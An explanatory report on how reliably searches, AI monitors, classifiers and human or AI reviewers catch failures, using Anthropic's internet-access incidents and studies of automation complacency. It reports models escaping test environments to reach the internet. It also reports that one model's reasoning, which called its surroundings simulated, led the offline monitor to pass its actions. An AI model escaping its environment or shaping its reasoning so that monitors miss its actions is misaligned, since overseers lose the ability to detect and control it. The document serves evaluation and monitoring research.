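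Before disclosing its first three cybersecurity incidents in July 2026, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. The scan relied on an AI agent's search, which missed a set of transcripts in which a model also had internet access. Anthropic came across them in August while assembling material for METR, and they contained the fourth incident. Reading the first 141,000 transcripts more carefully would apparently not have revealed this incident, because it was not among them.

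Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

The mark-and-recapture formula for estimating undiscovered faults gives only weak evidence that the searches found every incident. The first search found three incidents and the second found the same three plus one more, so the estimated total is 3 × 4 / 3 = 4. The formula assumes that the searches were independent, but both relied on language models, and Anthropic already knew about all four incidents when it ran the second one. Treating the four as control cases also gives weak evidence, because a search that catches four out of four could still have a sensitivity as low as 47%, the 95% lower limit. The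 first stage is a better reason for confidence, since a model can hardly use the internet without leaving an address in the transcript.

Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had analysed in depth. The offline monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, is Claude Opus 4.8 with special instructions and a second filter. The auto-mode classifier blocks dangerous actions in Claude Code before they happen.

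| Share of actions flagged or blocked | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline monitor | about 1% | about 50% during the attack | Some, after the model described the harm |
| Offline monitor without the model's reasoning | about 50% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Auto-mode classifier | 66% | 55% | 7% |

The offline monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, which Anthropic considers the most worrying. The model had written in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to treat its actions as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the flag rate rose from about 1% to about 50%. Removing it would probably have made detection worse for the internal research model, where the monitor flagged none of the tool calls or results and relied on the model's own remarks about the harm. Running the monitor both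 with and without the reasoning would probably have caught all three incidents, but with more false alarms.

Anthropic's cyber classifiers, which block users from getting help with attacks, would have stopped all three runs within the first 7,000 tokens because the instructions described an offensive exercise. A classifier that blocks every such exercise has a sensitivity of 100% and a false-alarm rate close to 100%, so it can't distinguish runs that go wrong from runs that don't. When applied to the actions alone, the classifiers still flagged more than 40% of turns in each transcript, including many from before the model had reached the internet.

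Newer monitors that block actions in real time caught the behaviour reliably. Anthropic built them to detect models escaping from their test environments, so this is little evidence of how well they would catch other kinds of failure. Its pre-release tests did not reveal the risk of these incidents, because none of them gave a model a task with no permitted solution along with mixed signs of whether its environment was real.

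### Errors that automated review exposed

Automated review also finds real errors that people have missed, such as the faults that Epoch AI's AI-assisted review exposed in FrontierMath.

The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic published in April 2026, contains a smaller case. One test asked models about things that don't exist, and counted a model as dishonest if it rejected the false premise when asked directly but answered as if it were true when a question assumed it. The text describes Mythos Preview as the most consistent model, yet the chart's caption reads "Dishonesty rate" and Mythos Preview has the highest bar, at 80%. A chart of hallucination rates has the same problem. Most likely both charts are mislabelled and show the rate of good behaviour rather than bad.

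A reader who had noticed the problem with the first chart uploaded the document to Claude Opus 4.6 and asked it to find any issues in the plots. The model flagged that chart first, then the second. Anthropic corrected several other mistakes on 8 April, including a quotation attributed to the wrong model, but left both captions unchanged. It is unclear whether a later revision fixed them.

This one success doesn't give a detection rate, and the reader had seen the problem before the model did. It does show that such a check can take little effort, since a single general request led the model to flag two contradictions that Anthropic's own review had missed. The model could find them because each result appeared in both the text and the chart. If the text had repeated the caption's mistake, there would have been no contradiction to find.

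### Whether people look less closely

Psychologists have studied this question in people who supervise automated systems. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments and found that people become complacent when they have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. An evaluator with a release deadline and a row of passed checks is in a fairly similar situation.

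According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, clinicians tend to accept a machine's advice and stop looking for evidence, and this tendency is reportedly strongest when the machine advises that a case is normal. They are also least likely to catch errors when the system has generally been reliable. Researchers may therefore scrutinize an automated check's result least when it passes a faulty pipeline after passing a hundred sound ones.

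*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) reports an experiment closer to AI evaluation, in which 36 people completed Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made automated checks fail, and sometimes had a defect that the checks missed. Participants readily spotted the defects that made checks fail, but they often missed the others while feeling very confident. Many reviewed the code, but with generic checks that couldn't have exposed the problem, and some saw evidence of the defect and misread it.

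This supports the premise that people take a passed check as a sign of soundness. It is weaker evidence that the pass made them careless, because no group worked without any checks and the silent defects may have been harder to find. The participants were also programmers of varying experience doing assigned tasks, not evaluators whose published results depended on the code.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) predicts that a reviewer who overrates the author of a draft will check less and let more errors through. In all 20 reviews where the reviewer looked up a line exposing a wrong figure, the reviewer corrected it. All 16 errors that got through came from reviews where the reviewer had not looked at such a line. In this experiment, reviewers missed errors because they checked too little, rather than because they misjudged what they saw. This is encouraging, since an evaluator can more easily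 require a reviewer to look at certain evidence than improve the reviewer's judgement.

The cleanest evidence comes from AI reviewers. In their main study, Liu and Gao asked language models from four vendors to audit 916 pairs of flawed and repaired functions, and varied only the notes that came with the code. Some notes contained false assurances that a missing safety check was present, and others contained false warnings that an existing check was missing. Compared with true notes about the same operations, false assurances lowered detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False warnings never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models looked for the safety check and found it.

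Liu and Gao then repeated the test on seven new models with a hypothesis fixed in advance. False assurances again had more influence than false warnings, though the size of the effect varied between models. In the earlier calculation, a drop of 19 points would lower a reviewer's sensitivity from 60% to 41%, and the chance of an error after a pass would rise from 23% to 30%. A false "pass" from one check can therefore weaken the next, even if the two have nothing else in common.

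### When a check earns trust

Before relying on a check, evaluators have to test it in the form in which it will run. A new prompt roughly doubled Claude Code's detection rate, so a figure for one prompt may not apply to another. Evaluators also have to test all the stages together. If a monitor's first stage catches 80% of incidents and its second stage keeps 80% of those, the whole monitor catches 64%. In April 2026, Anthropic corrected its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview to clarify that its attempts to defeat its own monitoring had covered one key component, not the full system.

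The control cases should include deletions as well as mistakes, with separate results for each kind of error. Skepthical's overall rate was 71%, but it missed more than half of the citation errors in astrophysics. For deletions, a simple rule often works better than a language model. Litvak cites research in which models struggled to identify deleted passages even when they were given the original. A script can detect missing scenario files or graded episodes by counting them, provided someone has told it how many to expect.

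Telling an AI reviewer to be careful is not enough. In Liu and Gao's study, the best instruction against trusting the notes failed on new data. Checking each note against the code in a separate step, then showing the reviewer which notes were false, worked better. On 300 new pairs, this raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points, without lowering it when the notes were true. A second model's gain was half as large and could have been due to chance. Skepthical's results on citations point the same way, since Claude Code could have retrieved the same papers but never did so on its own.

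An evaluator who searches transcripts also needs a list of every run, taken from a source that the search doesn't control, such as billing records or server logs. Comparing that list with the transcripts searched would reveal missing transcripts without anyone having to read them.

People should keep auditing a random sample of the passes, because only the passes can contain errors that the check missed. *Counting the Bandages* gives a rule for when to stop. If review isn't worthwhile when the error rate is below *q*, about 3/*q* clean audits in a row are enough, by the same arithmetic as for control cases. In the paper's own experiment, the threshold was 4.5%, which requires 67 clean audits. The AI that drafted the briefs made no natural errors in 140 briefs, which puts its error rate below 2.1%, so review could have stopped.

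But the 140 briefs came from only 20 packets of source material, and *Counting the Bandages* acknowledges that treating them as independent is generous. If briefs from the same packet tend to be right or wrong together, the effective number of audits could be as low as 20. The upper limit on the error rate would then be 14%, about three times the threshold, and the reviewers would have to keep reviewing. Evaluators face the same problem when thousands of episodes come from a few dozen scenarios, so they need to audit episodes from as many different scenarios as possible.
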